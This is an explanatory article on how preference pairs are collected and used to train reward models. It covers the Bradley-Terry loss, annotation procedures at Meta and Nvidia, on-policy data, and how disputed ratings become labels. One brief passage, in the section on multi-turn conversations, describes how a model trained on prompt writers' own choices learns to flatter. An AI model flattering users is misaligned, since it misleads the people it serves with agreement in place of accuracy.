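# Preference pairs and capability-specific preference data for training reward models

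## What is a preference pair, and what does a reward model learn from it?

A language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, where it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. A pretrained model continues text rather than answering questions. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B continues "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. Post-training, which covers all the training after pretraining, turns such a model into an assistant. Much of it depends on judgements of quality that nobody knows how to write down as a rule. Developers collect these judgements by showing a person two answers and asking which is better. They then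 train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, so that it can score answers that no person has read.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used a reward model in training Llama 3. Annotators compared pairs of responses, and Meta trained the reward model on these comparisons. For each prompt, Meta then sampled between 10 and 30 responses from its latest chat model and kept the one with the highest reward score, a step called rejection sampling. Meta next used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train a model to reproduce the kept responses and those in data from other sources. It then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs directly, without a reward model. The improved model generated responses for the next batch of comparisons, and Meta ran this loop six times.

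Other developers end training with reinforcement learning. The policy (the language model being trained) generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm updates the policy to make higher-scoring answers more likely.

The statistics behind preference pairs are much older than language models. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model of paired comparisons in 1952. By the early 2010s, several groups were training simple agents from human rankings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to deep neural networks, using people's comparisons of short clips of Atari games and simulated robots. Researchers at OpenAI extended the method to text, including summaries, in 2019 and 2020. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then applied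 it to a wide range of instructions. Its labellers preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

InstructGPT's sequence of SFT, reward model and reinforcement learning no longer describes how frontier models are trained. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces a shift towards reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answer, and then, in 2026, towards training separate specialists in mathematics, code and other domains and merging them into one model. Developers still train on preferences for qualities that a program cannot easily check, which Lambert describes as style and "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify".

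### Two answers and a verdict

A preference pair is one prompt with two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Lambert gives a typical example in *Lecture 2* of a course on the subject. The prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other mentions light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff". The annotator picks the first. Annotators can also rank a longer list of responses, which is then split into pairs. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine responses per prompt, which yielded 6 to 36 pairs.

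Comparing two answers is often easier for an annotator than writing a good one or scoring each. Writing a good answer takes the skill that the model is supposed to acquire, whereas judging often takes less. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. No person can demonstrate a backflip in that body, and it is unclear how to write a formula for a good one, but anybody can see which of two attempts came closer. Scoring answers is difficult because the annotator has to apply the same scale to hundreds of items. Christiano and colleagues found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

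It is less clear whether comparisons are also better for the learning algorithm. The same team fitted a reward model to the tasks' true scores, with no human judgments involved. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, where the size of the reward varied a lot, but neither kind of data was consistently better on the Atari games. The case for pairs therefore rests mostly on people finding it easier to compare than to score, and the evidence for that comes from clips of one or two seconds that contractors judged in three to five seconds. Two long answers about a contract, or two versions of a program, take much more work to compare.

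A comparison doesn't require either answer to be good. If both answers to a sum are wrong, the annotator may still prefer one, which is then recorded as chosen. Meta's procedure allowed for this by letting annotators edit the answer they chose and ranking the edited version above the original. Annotators also make predictable mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that they may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

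Prompts with several equally correct answers also cause trouble. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven, and a preference between two of them reflects only taste or chance. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes a set of such questions. It tests whether a reward model scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is wider than the spread among the correct ones.

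### From the verdict to a number

A reward model is usually a language model with its final layer replaced. That layer converts the network's internal state into probabilities for the next token. Ouyang and colleagues removed it from their fine-tuned model and had the network output a single number instead. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* describes a common design in which a small linear layer computes this number from the internal state at the last token, when the network has processed the prompt and the whole response. The reward model can be smaller than the policy. OpenAI used one with 6 billion parameters for policies of up to 175 billion, partly to save computation and partly because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

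No annotator ever supplied a number, so the training has to get one out of the verdicts. This is the job of the Bradley-Terry model. It assigns each item a positive strength and assumes that item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). A neural network's output can be negative, so one writes each strength as the exponential of a score r. Dividing top and bottom by the exponential of the chosen response's score then leaves an expression in the difference alone:

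```
P(chosen beats rejected) = exp(r_chosen) / (exp(r_chosen) + exp(r_rejected))
                         = 1 / (1 + exp(-(r_chosen - r_rejected)))
                         = sigmoid(r_chosen - r_rejected)

loss = -log sigmoid(r_chosen - r_rejected)
```

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), turns any number into a probability. The loss for each pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's verdict. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average loss over all pairs, which amounts to making the recorded verdicts as likely as possible under the model.

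Suppose the reward model scores the Rayleigh answer 2.0 and the vague one 1.0. The gap is 1, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers the Rayleigh answer is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the annotator had picked the vague answer instead, the predicted chance of that choice would be 0.27 and the loss would be 1.31. Christiano and colleagues liken the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players predicts the chance that one beats the other. A gap of 1 is about 174 points on the usual Elo scale.

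| Chosen score minus rejected score | Probability given to the verdict | Loss | Strength of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |

The last column is the slope of the loss, 1 minus the probability, which determines how strongly a pair pushes the two scores apart. The push grows towards 1 as the model scores the rejected response further above the preferred one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the push as largest for pairs with similar scores, but that is true only among pairs the model already ranks correctly.

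Training concentrates on the pairs that the model has not yet learned, which is usually desirable. But a careless mistake in labeling an easy pair affects the model more than a correct label does, because the loss treats an annotator's mistake the same way as a model's error. Christiano and colleagues partly protected against this by assuming that people answer at random 10 percent of the time. Under that assumption, the predicted probability of any label is at least 5 percent, so the loss on a single label cannot exceed about 3.0.

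### What the verdicts leave out

Ouyang and colleagues reported that their reward models correctly predicted 72.4 percent of choices by labellers whose comparisons were used in training, and 69.6 percent of choices by other labellers. The labellers agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, so a reward model predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller would have. These figures don't show whether the labellers were right.

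The label also doesn't record why the answer won. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) makes this its main criticism of the Bradley-Terry approach, because the model has to infer which qualities mattered from patterns across many similar pairs. The Rayleigh answer has the right mechanism, but it is also slightly longer, more formal and more technical, and each of these qualities fits the label equally well. The model can learn which of them matters only from pairs in which they don't all belong to the same answer, such as a pair where a plain, correct answer beats a formal one. If the data contain few such pairs, a high score may partly reflect tone.

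Giving each response a single score also assumes that all responses to a prompt sit on one line. If A beats B with probability 0.73 and B beats C with probability 0.73, both score gaps are 1, so the gap from A to C has to be 2 and A must beat C with probability 0.88. But people may notice accuracy in one pair and layout in the next, and can end up preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that scores can reproduce the comparisons if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every such loop. When they do not, training still returns a set of scores, but these are a compromise that can reverse the order people would have given on careful reflection. Lambert's lecture therefore seems right to call the Bradley-Terry form "a useful approximation".

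### The free constant in every prompt

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding any constant c to both doesn't change it: (r_chosen + c) − (r_rejected + c) = r_chosen − r_rejected. The constant can differ between prompts, since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt.

The chosen and rejected answers to the sky question score 2 and 1. If the chosen and rejected answers to a second prompt, about a bug in a Python program, score 7 and 6, each pair has a loss of 0.31. Subtracting 6 from both Python scores leaves 1 and 0 and doesn't change either loss, but the rejected Python answer now scores below the chosen sky answer instead of far above it. The preference data doesn't favour either set of scores, because the pairs fix score differences within a prompt and provide no direct information about how scores compare across prompts.

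This does no harm when picking the best of several answers to one prompt. It matters when developers pool answers to many prompts and keep the high scorers, as Meta did when it counted training examples in the top quarter of reward scores as high quality. Ouyang and colleagues noticed the arbitrary constant and shifted their reward model so that human-written answers averaged zero. Because they applied the same shift to every prompt, it set the zero point of the scale but did not make scores comparable across prompts.

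*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how much the constants vary. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of responses with human helpfulness ratings, differences between prompts accounted for 34 to 64 percent of the variation in the scores of six open reward models, but about zero percent of the variation in the human ratings. This could suggest that the prompt-level variation is noise and should be removed by subtracting each prompt's average score.

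They tried subtracting the averages on an earlier dataset, HelpSteer, keeping the top 30 percent of a pool of responses. The responses selected by raw score had an average rating between 3.20 and 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, against 2.83 for a random choice. Subtracting the averages lowered the rating for all six models, by between 0.07 and 0.33 points. Three of the six had learned from pairs alone, and these lost at least 0.15 points each, so their constants held information that the loss did not require them to learn. This is probably because one network scores every prompt, and what it learns about good answers to some prompts carries over to others. The value of the constants must depend on the data, though, since the human ratings differ from prompt to prompt in HelpSteer but hardly do in HelpSteer2.

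A more dependable way to set the level of a reward model's scores is to add a training term that ties each prompt's average score to its average human rating. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on HelpSteer's ratings with and without this term. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained with the term selected responses across prompts that were rated 0.12 points higher than those selected by the model trained without it. The model without the term was marginally better at ordering responses to the same prompt, ranking 76.1 percent of pairs correctly compared with 75.3 percent.

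## How do annotators compare two answers?

Before annotators compare two answers, someone has to choose the prompt, have two models answer it, and decide what the annotators will see and which options they will have. These decisions affect the annotators' judgments, and so what the reward model learns. Few developers have published their procedures in detail. Meta described its procedure for Llama 3 in 2024, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) described how Nvidia built an open dataset of 40,476 comparisons. The two procedures differ at almost every step, partly because Meta wanted to improve its own model, while Nvidia wanted data that anyone could train on.

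| | Meta, for Llama 3 | Wang and colleagues, for Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Annotators' own, in live conversations | Real users' earlier conversations with ChatGPT |
| Answers | Two different versions of Meta's models | Two of 17 models from several developers |
| Strength of preference | Four levels: significantly better, better, slightly better, marginally better | Three levels in each direction, plus "neither response is valid" |
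| Annotators per comparison | Not disclosed | 3 to 5 |
| Written reason | None described | 10 to 50 words |
| Editing of the winner | Yes, for some prompts | No |
| Repetition | Six rounds, with harder prompts as the model improved | One collection, using models popular in August 2024 |

### The prompt and the two answers

Meta's annotators talked to the models and compared two answers at each turn. Meta had chosen two-way comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023, mainly because the format let it collect a wide variety of prompts. As Llama 3 improved, Meta made the prompts more complex and aimed them at what the model still did badly. Nvidia took its prompts from ShareGPT and WildChat, two public collections of ChatGPT conversations. It sampled the code and multilingual prompts by language and the rest by topic and complexity.

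Nvidia's annotators first had to flag prompts that nobody should rate. The list covered personal information, events after July 2024, requests for more than 2,000 words, medical, legal or financial advice, and unsafe content, even when requested for fiction. These rules spare annotators questions they cannot judge, but a reward model trained only on this dataset gets no comparisons between answers to medical questions, such as those about chest pain, and has to extrapolate from other subjects.

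Meta and Nvidia both had two different models answer each prompt. After each round, Meta deployed several versions of its model, trained on different mixtures of data, so one might be stronger at code than another. Nvidia's 17 models included small ones, such as Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma, and Nvidia's own 340-billion-parameter Nemotron 4. Answers from different models are more likely to differ in a way that matters, but they don't always. Lambert's *Preference Data* shows two test versions of ChatGPT giving almost the same answer, which left little to choose between.

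Some researchers therefore select pairs for their differences. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether people like an assistant to use stored information about them. For each participant, a language model picked, from 100 candidate pairs, the 15 in which the stored information had made the most difference. This gives people a difference to judge, but it leaves fewer close calls in the data. A reward model has to make many close calls when it picks the best of 30 answers from one strong model.

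### The screen

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an early interface from Anthropic. A crowdworker chatted with the model, saw two responses and picked the more helpful and honest one. In sessions meant to provoke bad behavior, the worker picked the more harmful response. Anthropic assessed these workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, not on whether they agreed about the answers. It assumed that people who write well and draw the model into interesting discussions also judge responses well.

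Companies also collect comparisons from ordinary users. ChatGPT has shown people two answers side by side, and the public site Arena lets visitors compare two models, with the option to declare a tie. A thumbs-up button is simpler, but it doesn't produce a pair because it rates a single answer. Lambert notes that researchers have hardly studied how small changes to an interface affect people's choices. Speed can also matter, because users may think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it replies too fast.

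Annotators comparing long answers may make up their minds after a few paragraphs. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) tried to prevent this with a fixed reading order for its 16 annotators, who compared research reports labelled only "Report 1" and "Report 2". They first noted what the query asked for, then read both reports in full without comparing them. Next, they reread the reports side by side and compared them on four dimensions. Finally, they chose one, with no option of a tie, and wrote down the main reason.

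Annotators can also assess each answer separately before comparing them. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), annotators first scored each response for factual grounding, safety and format, then ranked the responses side by side. They also saw an analysis of the user's intent and reference notes from a search. The notes help annotators check facts, but the analysis is riskier because it came from the model whose answers they were judging. If that model misinterpreted the query, the annotators could easily do the same.

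### The instructions

Nvidia instructed annotators to rate each response from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness. Annotators had to base their preference on these ratings, giving priority to helpfulness, then correctness, then clarity. Length and complexity could decide the preference only when everything else was equal.

Annotators also had to weigh mistakes by their effect instead of counting them. Wang and colleagues give an example about who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One response correctly names Spain but gives the wrong date and city. The other gives the correct date and city but names England. The first response is better despite its two mistakes, because the user asked who won.

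When two responses seemed equally good, annotators had to mark the shorter one as slightly better. This may keep a reward model from learning to favor long answers. But some "slightly better" labels therefore reflect Nvidia's rule rather than the annotator's preference, and it's impossible to tell which from the label alone.

### How much better?

On most scales, which researchers call Likert scales, annotators rate how much better the winner is. Meta's four levels, applied in either direction, give eight possible answers, and Anthropic's early scale also had eight points. An even number of points forces annotators to pick a winner, while an odd number allows a tie. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, which used five points, participants chose "about the same" in 18 percent of the judgements that passed quality checks. Developers usually reduce these grades to a chosen and a rejected response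 before training.

Words such as "better" and "much better" mean different things to different people, so Nvidia tied them to the helpfulness ratings. "Slightly better" required a difference of at most one point, "better" one or two points, and "much better" at least two. Annotators could say that neither response was valid only if both were rated 1 or 2 for helpfulness.

Differences between groups of annotators remained. Nvidia used two companies to recruit and manage annotators. Scale AI handled general, scientific and coding prompts, and Translated handled multilingual ones. The combined verdicts from Scale AI's annotators clustered around "better" for one answer or the other, while those from Translated's clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to judge more firmly, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and produced more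 similar answers. Each company had different prompts, so it is impossible to tell from the data which explanation is right. A developer may therefore be wrong to assume that "better" means the same strength of preference in both sets.

People don't always agree with themselves either. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0 percent of cases, with a move to "about the same" counted as a change. They were consistent in 73.9 percent of cases where they had first called one response much better, and in 58.6 percent where they had called it slightly better. The 58.6 percent is based on only 29 comparisons, too few to distinguish it from chance. Still, these people were judging answers to their own questions, so they knew what the user wanted better than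 any hired annotator would.

### Reasons and edits

After choosing, Nvidia's annotators wrote one or two sentences explaining why. Each explanation opened with a fixed formula, such as "@Response 1 is slightly better than @Response 2", and Nvidia banned vague statements, lists and phrases like "I think that". A reviewer can then check the choice against the explanation.

Wang and colleagues searched these notes for keywords. About 49 percent contained a word connected with correctness, such as "accurate" or "missing", and about the same share contained a word connected with clarity. About 31 percent mentioned length or detail. That share was higher for code, at 38 percent, because the instructions required annotators to check whether programs contained enough comments. These counts understate what people noticed, because the notes were limited to one or two sentences and averaged only 215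 characters. Notes in Nvidia's previous dataset, which had no such limit, averaged 483 characters and mentioned every quality more often.

When Meta's annotators edited a winning answer, they either rewrote it themselves or told the model what was wrong and had it revise the text. Editing takes more work than picking the better answer, and a person's rewrite may no longer resemble what the model would write.

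### When the prompt is a conversation

Many requests depend on earlier messages, so developers let annotators continue the conversation after each comparison. Suppose an annotator asks why the sky is blue and picks the answer about Rayleigh scattering. That answer becomes part of the conversation, and the other is left out. The annotator then asks why sunsets are red, sees two new answers, and picks again.

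Meta later split each conversation into one example per turn. The first example contains the question about the sky and its two answers. The second contains a prompt, made up of the sky question, the chosen answer and the question about sunsets, and the two answers to the sunset question. A conversation with four turns therefore yields four comparisons. The conversations that Meta collected for Llama 3 averaged 3.8 turns.

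Lambert warns that this splitting can bias the training data. One reason is that a long conversation contributes many examples that share most of their text. Another is that each conversation continues from the better answer, so the data includes few cases where the assistant has to recover from a bad one.

Inspired by the researcher John Schulman, Lambert also asks whether the person who writes the prompt should judge the answers. Someone who has just stated an opinion may prefer the answer that agrees with it, and a model trained on such choices learns to flatter. Having someone else judge would avoid this, but the writer would have to wait for each judgment before sending the next message, which makes live conversation impractical.

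Nvidia used existing conversations instead of live ones. It kept the users' messages, replaced ChatGPT's replies with replies from its own pool of models, and had annotators compare only the final answers. A user's second message may therefore respond to something that the new reply doesn't contain, but Nvidia's researchers inspected about a hundred of these conversations by hand and concluded that such mismatches were rare.

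### Who judges, and who checks

More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions worked on Nvidia's dataset. About 57 percent of the annotators for general prompts were in the United States, while those for code were mainly in the United States (25 percent), India (20 percent) and Egypt (15 percent). Annotators for scientific and coding prompts needed relevant degrees or work experience.

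Annotators could use a search engine to check facts, but Nvidia barred them from using language models, and both vendors took measures to enforce this. An annotator who pastes two answers into a chatbot and copies its choice adds that chatbot's preferences to the data under a human label. Nvidia also checked whether annotators tended to favor the first or second response. On its scale from −3 to 3, the average score was −0.003, so neither position had a noticeable advantage.

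Quality checks can remove a substantial part of the data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform for research studies, and discarded 151 of 972 judgements because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behavior. Nvidia had three to five people judge each pair independently, which makes it possible to spot an annotator whose judgements differ from the others'.

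### Why the model in training should write the answers

Meta compared answers from its own latest models, which makes its data on-policy. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) defines on-policy preference data as pairs that come from the model being trained or a recent version of it. Lambert uses the term more loosely, for responses from the same family of models.

Such data is useful because a model's mistakes change as it improves. An early model may answer the sky question with talk of "the atmosphere and stuff", and a reward model can learn to reject this by checking for the words "Rayleigh scattering". A later model always uses those words but sometimes claims that blue light has the longer wavelength. The old comparisons don't contain this mistake, so the reward model may score the right and wrong explanations equally. Meta ran into this general problem with Llama 2 and collected new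 comparisons from the latest model before each round of training. For Llama 3, it trained the reward model on comparisons from every round but used mainly the most recent batches for DPO.

*CroCo* (2026) tested the effect on DPO directly. Training a multilingual model, EuroLLM-9B, on pairs of its own responses came out ahead in 10 of 14 settings. The same procedure with responses from another model, aya-3B, gained at most 1.7 points and often had no effect or slightly lowered scores. *CroCo* attributes the gap to which model wrote the responses, not to their quality. But aya-3B is much smaller than EuroLLM-9B, so weaker responses could explain part of the gap.

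The advantage of training on a model's own responses may depend on the stage of training. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) trained several models with two rounds of DPO, using their own responses, other models' responses, or one after the other. Llama 3 consistently did better with its own. Other models' responses were more effective early in training, and a model's own became more effective later. Meta's practice with Llama 2 fits this pattern. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Meta started with 1.5 million public comparisons and kept them in the mixture after collecting its own data.

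The evidence that on-policy data matters is less direct for reward models. Lambert cites Malik and colleagues, who used 17 reward models to train one policy with reinforcement learning. Reasonably accurate reward models from the policy's own family raised its average score on nine tasks from 54.1 to around 60. Some of the most accurate reward models came from a different family and often failed to improve the policy, though they were still good at picking the best of 16 finished answers. Results also dropped when a reward model had learned from a different set of prompts. The experiment did not isolate the effect of who wrote the responses in the training pairs.

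Nvidia's results suggest that a reward model can learn a lot from other models' answers. Wang and colleagues trained one based on Llama 3.3 70B, which wasn't among the 17 models that wrote the responses. It scored 82.4 percent on RM-Bench, a test of whether reward models pick the better answer, about 10 points above the previous best. RM-Bench doesn't show how well the reward model would guide a policy whose answers keep changing. Fresh comparisons probably matter most for guiding such a policy and for DPO, and less when a reward model only chooses among finished answers.

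A developer could collect comparisons continuously and update the model after each small batch. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) did this at Google DeepMind in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, and with fewer than 20,000 labels they matched conventional training on 200,000. Their method also chose comparisons based on where it estimated the reward model was uncertain, so the reduction in labels can't be attributed solely to using responses from the latest model. They extrapolate that the gain will reach a factor of 1,000 with a million labels. Continuous collection also requires people to be available whenever the model is training, so most developers compromise by collecting comparisons in larger batches.

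### Vendors, weekly batches and money

In their early projects, Anthropic and Meta gave annotators new models to compare roughly every week and trained on the results. Companies without their own annotators buy comparisons from a vendor. Lambert describes a typical small contract as lasting about six weeks and costing around $500,000. The buyer and vendor first agree on detailed instructions, and the vendor then delivers a batch of comparisons every week.

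The buyer often throws out much of the first batches, because both sides are still working out what they want. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. If it isn't, the team has to keep collecting comparisons between answers from models it doesn't trust. Delaying is difficult because vendors schedule their workers weeks or months ahead, especially for mathematics and code. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that never contributed to a final model. He also reports that some vendors delivered what they promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action. These are one practitioner's observations, and there are no public price lists to check them against.

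Little information about annotators' pay is public, and none of it gives the price of a single comparison. The participants recruited through Prolific earned $14 an hour, or about $7 for a session in which they described themselves and judged up to 15 pairs. Scale AI sets pay by project, skill and local living costs, while Translated guarantees at least the local minimum wage. Lambert writes in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that Arena reached annualized revenue of about $100 million within eight months of starting to sell comparisons of models to companies.

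Developers disclose little about how their annotators compare answers. As of 2026, Lambert knew of no open model whose developers had released both their human preference data and a full account of how they collected it. He regards Nvidia's datasets as the best public examples. Contracts often forbid publication by default. OpenAI published its labelling instructions for InstructGPT in 2022 but later deleted them, and Lambert recovered a copy. Without the instructions and the data, outsiders cannot check whether a finished model behaves the way its annotators were told to prefer.

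Microsoft AI's 2026 technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* discloses more than most, but mainly about evaluation, and it describes the human training data in only a few sentences. Annotators from several vendors scored two or more responses side by side from 1 to 5, and the reward model learned to predict those scores. Microsoft then tested the reward model partly on annotator-rated answers that the policy had produced during training, which directly checks whether the reward model still works for the current policy.

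The evaluation used 1,276 prompts in English, some written by experts and some from users of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Raters managed by the vendor Surge AI had to pass several stages of screening. They marked each response as having no, minor or major issues with instruction following, accuracy, conciseness, completeness and style, then gave an overall preference on a seven-point scale. MAI-Thinking-1 won 49 percent of its comparisons with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, lost 45 percent and tied the rest. Its narrow lead came from conciseness and style, as raters found it no more accurate or complete.

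## How does a graded or disputed judgement become a binary label?

One annotator may call an answer slightly better while another calls the rival answer much better. The usual reward-model loss takes only one chosen and one rejected response, so it cannot represent the strength of a preference or a disagreement between annotators. Developers therefore tend to keep only which answer was preferred, and Lambert describes this as the most common practice. Researchers call the result a binary label, but they also use that term for a verdict on a single answer, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down.

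Comparisons and single-answer labels record different information. A comparison can record a wrong answer as chosen because the other was no better, while a single-answer label would record it as bad. A developer can build a preference pair from a good answer and a bad answer to the same prompt, but can't tell from a pair alone whether either answer was good.

A reward model can also learn from single-answer labels. With y = 1 for a good answer and y = 0 for a bad one, the usual loss is:

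```
loss = -[ y · log sigmoid(r) + (1 - y) · log(1 - sigmoid(r)) ]
```

An answer with a score of 2 has a predicted 0.88 chance of being good. The loss is 0.13 if the answer is labelled good and 2.13 if it is labelled bad. Adding a constant to every score would change this probability and both losses, so single-answer labels determine the overall level of the scores, which preference pairs leave undetermined. Lambert describes reward models trained this way to predict whether a solution is correct. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on single-answer labels.

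Splitting a preference pair into two separate labels, "good" for the chosen response and "bad" for the rejected one, works badly. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, trained a 27-billion-parameter reward model on about 80,000 pairs and tested it on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Accuracy was 93.8 percent with the ordinary pairwise loss and 87.6 percent with separate labels. On the easier chat prompts, it fell from 95.8 to 74.9 percent. This is probably because many rejected responses are good, but not as good as the chosen ones.

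### From several ratings to one label

Each pair in HelpSteer3-Preference has three to five ratings, from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Wang and colleagues removed any pair that at least one annotator had marked "neither response is valid". For each remaining pair, they kept the three ratings that agreed most with one another. If the highest and lowest of these were more than 2 apart, they excluded the pair. Otherwise they averaged the three and rounded to the nearest whole number. They published the pairs that rounded to 0 but didn't train reward models on them.

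| Ratings | Three kept | Spread | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2, +2, +1, −1 | +2, +2, +1 | 1 | 1.67 | +2, so the second response is chosen |
| +1, +1, −1 | All | 2 | 0.33 | 0, so not used for training |
| +2, −1, −1 | All | 3 | 0 | Excluded |

The scale has no zero, so ratings that favour different responses can pass the spread test only if each is +1 or −1. The mean of three such mixed ratings always rounds to 0, which excludes the pair from training. The three retained annotators therefore picked the same winner in every pair used for training.

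Ratings of +3, +3, +3, −3 and −3 become +3, "much better", although two of the five annotators thought the other answer was much better. With five ratings, the rule can never exclude a pair for its spread, because at least three must favour the same answer, and ratings that favour the same answer are at most 2 points apart. A three-to-two vote among five people can produce the strongest possible label, while a two-to-one vote among three always excludes the pair from the training data.

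### What an agreement of 0.89 means

Wang and colleagues report a quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89. This statistic is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. With quadratic weighting, a disagreement counts four times as much when the two ratings are twice as far apart. By convention, anything above 0.8 is strong agreement.

The filtering itself raises this figure. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) applied nearly the same rule to an earlier Nvidia dataset and measured kappa at each step. The raw ratings had a kappa of 0.489. Keeping the three most similar ratings and removing pairs with a wide spread raised it to 0.843, and removing pairs that averaged 0 raised it to 0.878.

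This effect can be strong. If three people chose among the six ratings at random, their kappa would be 0. The rule would keep for training only the quarter of pairs where all three landed on the same side, and kappa on those pairs would be about 0.8. Nvidia's annotators did far better than random, with a raw kappa of 0.489. But the kappa of 0.89 was measured on the cleaned labels, so we can infer little from it about how often two annotators would agree on a new pair.

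Cleaning improved the reward model, at least on RewardBench. The best version without further adjustments scored 93.7. Putting back the pairs whose ratings varied widely lowered the score to 92.7, and also averaging all the ratings, rather than the closest three, lowered it to 92.3. However, RewardBench consists largely of pairs with a definite answer, such as a correct program and an incorrect one. A reward model trained on pairs that people agree about should do well on it, even if the model has not learned to judge pairs that people disagree about.

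### Why annotators disagree

Removing disagreement is sensible if it is mostly noise. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether it is, using the individual ratings in two datasets. In MultiPref, four people compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five people rated each answer separately, and the difference between the two ratings served as the preference. Without filtering, agreement between raters (kappa) was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

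The researchers called a pair diverging if annotators picked different winners and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. Three of the researchers then sorted 50 diverging pairs from each dataset by cause, and could give a pair more than one. The main causes were:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
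|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty of the answer | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other 53, and more careful annotation would not settle which length is right. A HelpSteer2 user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as a robust and scalable server and the other imitated a command prompt, both of which are defensible readings of the request.

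Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects differences in what people want from an answer. The sample is small, and the three researchers agreed only moderately about the causes, with a kappa of just under 0.6. Their figures also suggest that filtering is still useful, because errors played a part in about a quarter of the HelpSteer2 disputes, and in those cases an annotator who missed the error was wrong.

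### What a reward model does with a disputed pair

A reward model should score two answers far apart when people agree on which is better and close together when they disagree. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models from Llama 3 8B on majority labels, then tested them on 500 new pairs each from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. On MultiPref, the reward model gave the answer it scored higher an average probability of 0.79 when annotators agreed, 0.80 when they diverged, and 0.82 when annotators on both sides had significant preferences. On HelpSteer2, the corresponding probabilities were 0.75, 0.72 and 0.73.

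Majority voting seems an obvious culprit, since it turns a three-to-one vote into the same label as a unanimous one. One alternative is to train on every rating as a separate example. This has the same effect as a soft label, the share p of annotators who preferred a given answer:

```
loss = -p · log sigmoid(gap) - (1 - p) · log sigmoid(-gap)
```

The loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals p. If a response gets three votes out of four, p is 0.75 and the best score gap is log 3, or about 1.1. With a majority label, widening the gap in favour of the majority's choice always lowers the loss. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes earlier work that weighted the two outcomes by preference probabilities in this way.

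In the experiment, training on every rating made the reward model less confident but no better at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones. Its average probabilities on MultiPref fell to 0.67 for agreed pairs and 0.66 for disputed ones. It apparently learned how much people disagree overall, but not which answers they disagree about.

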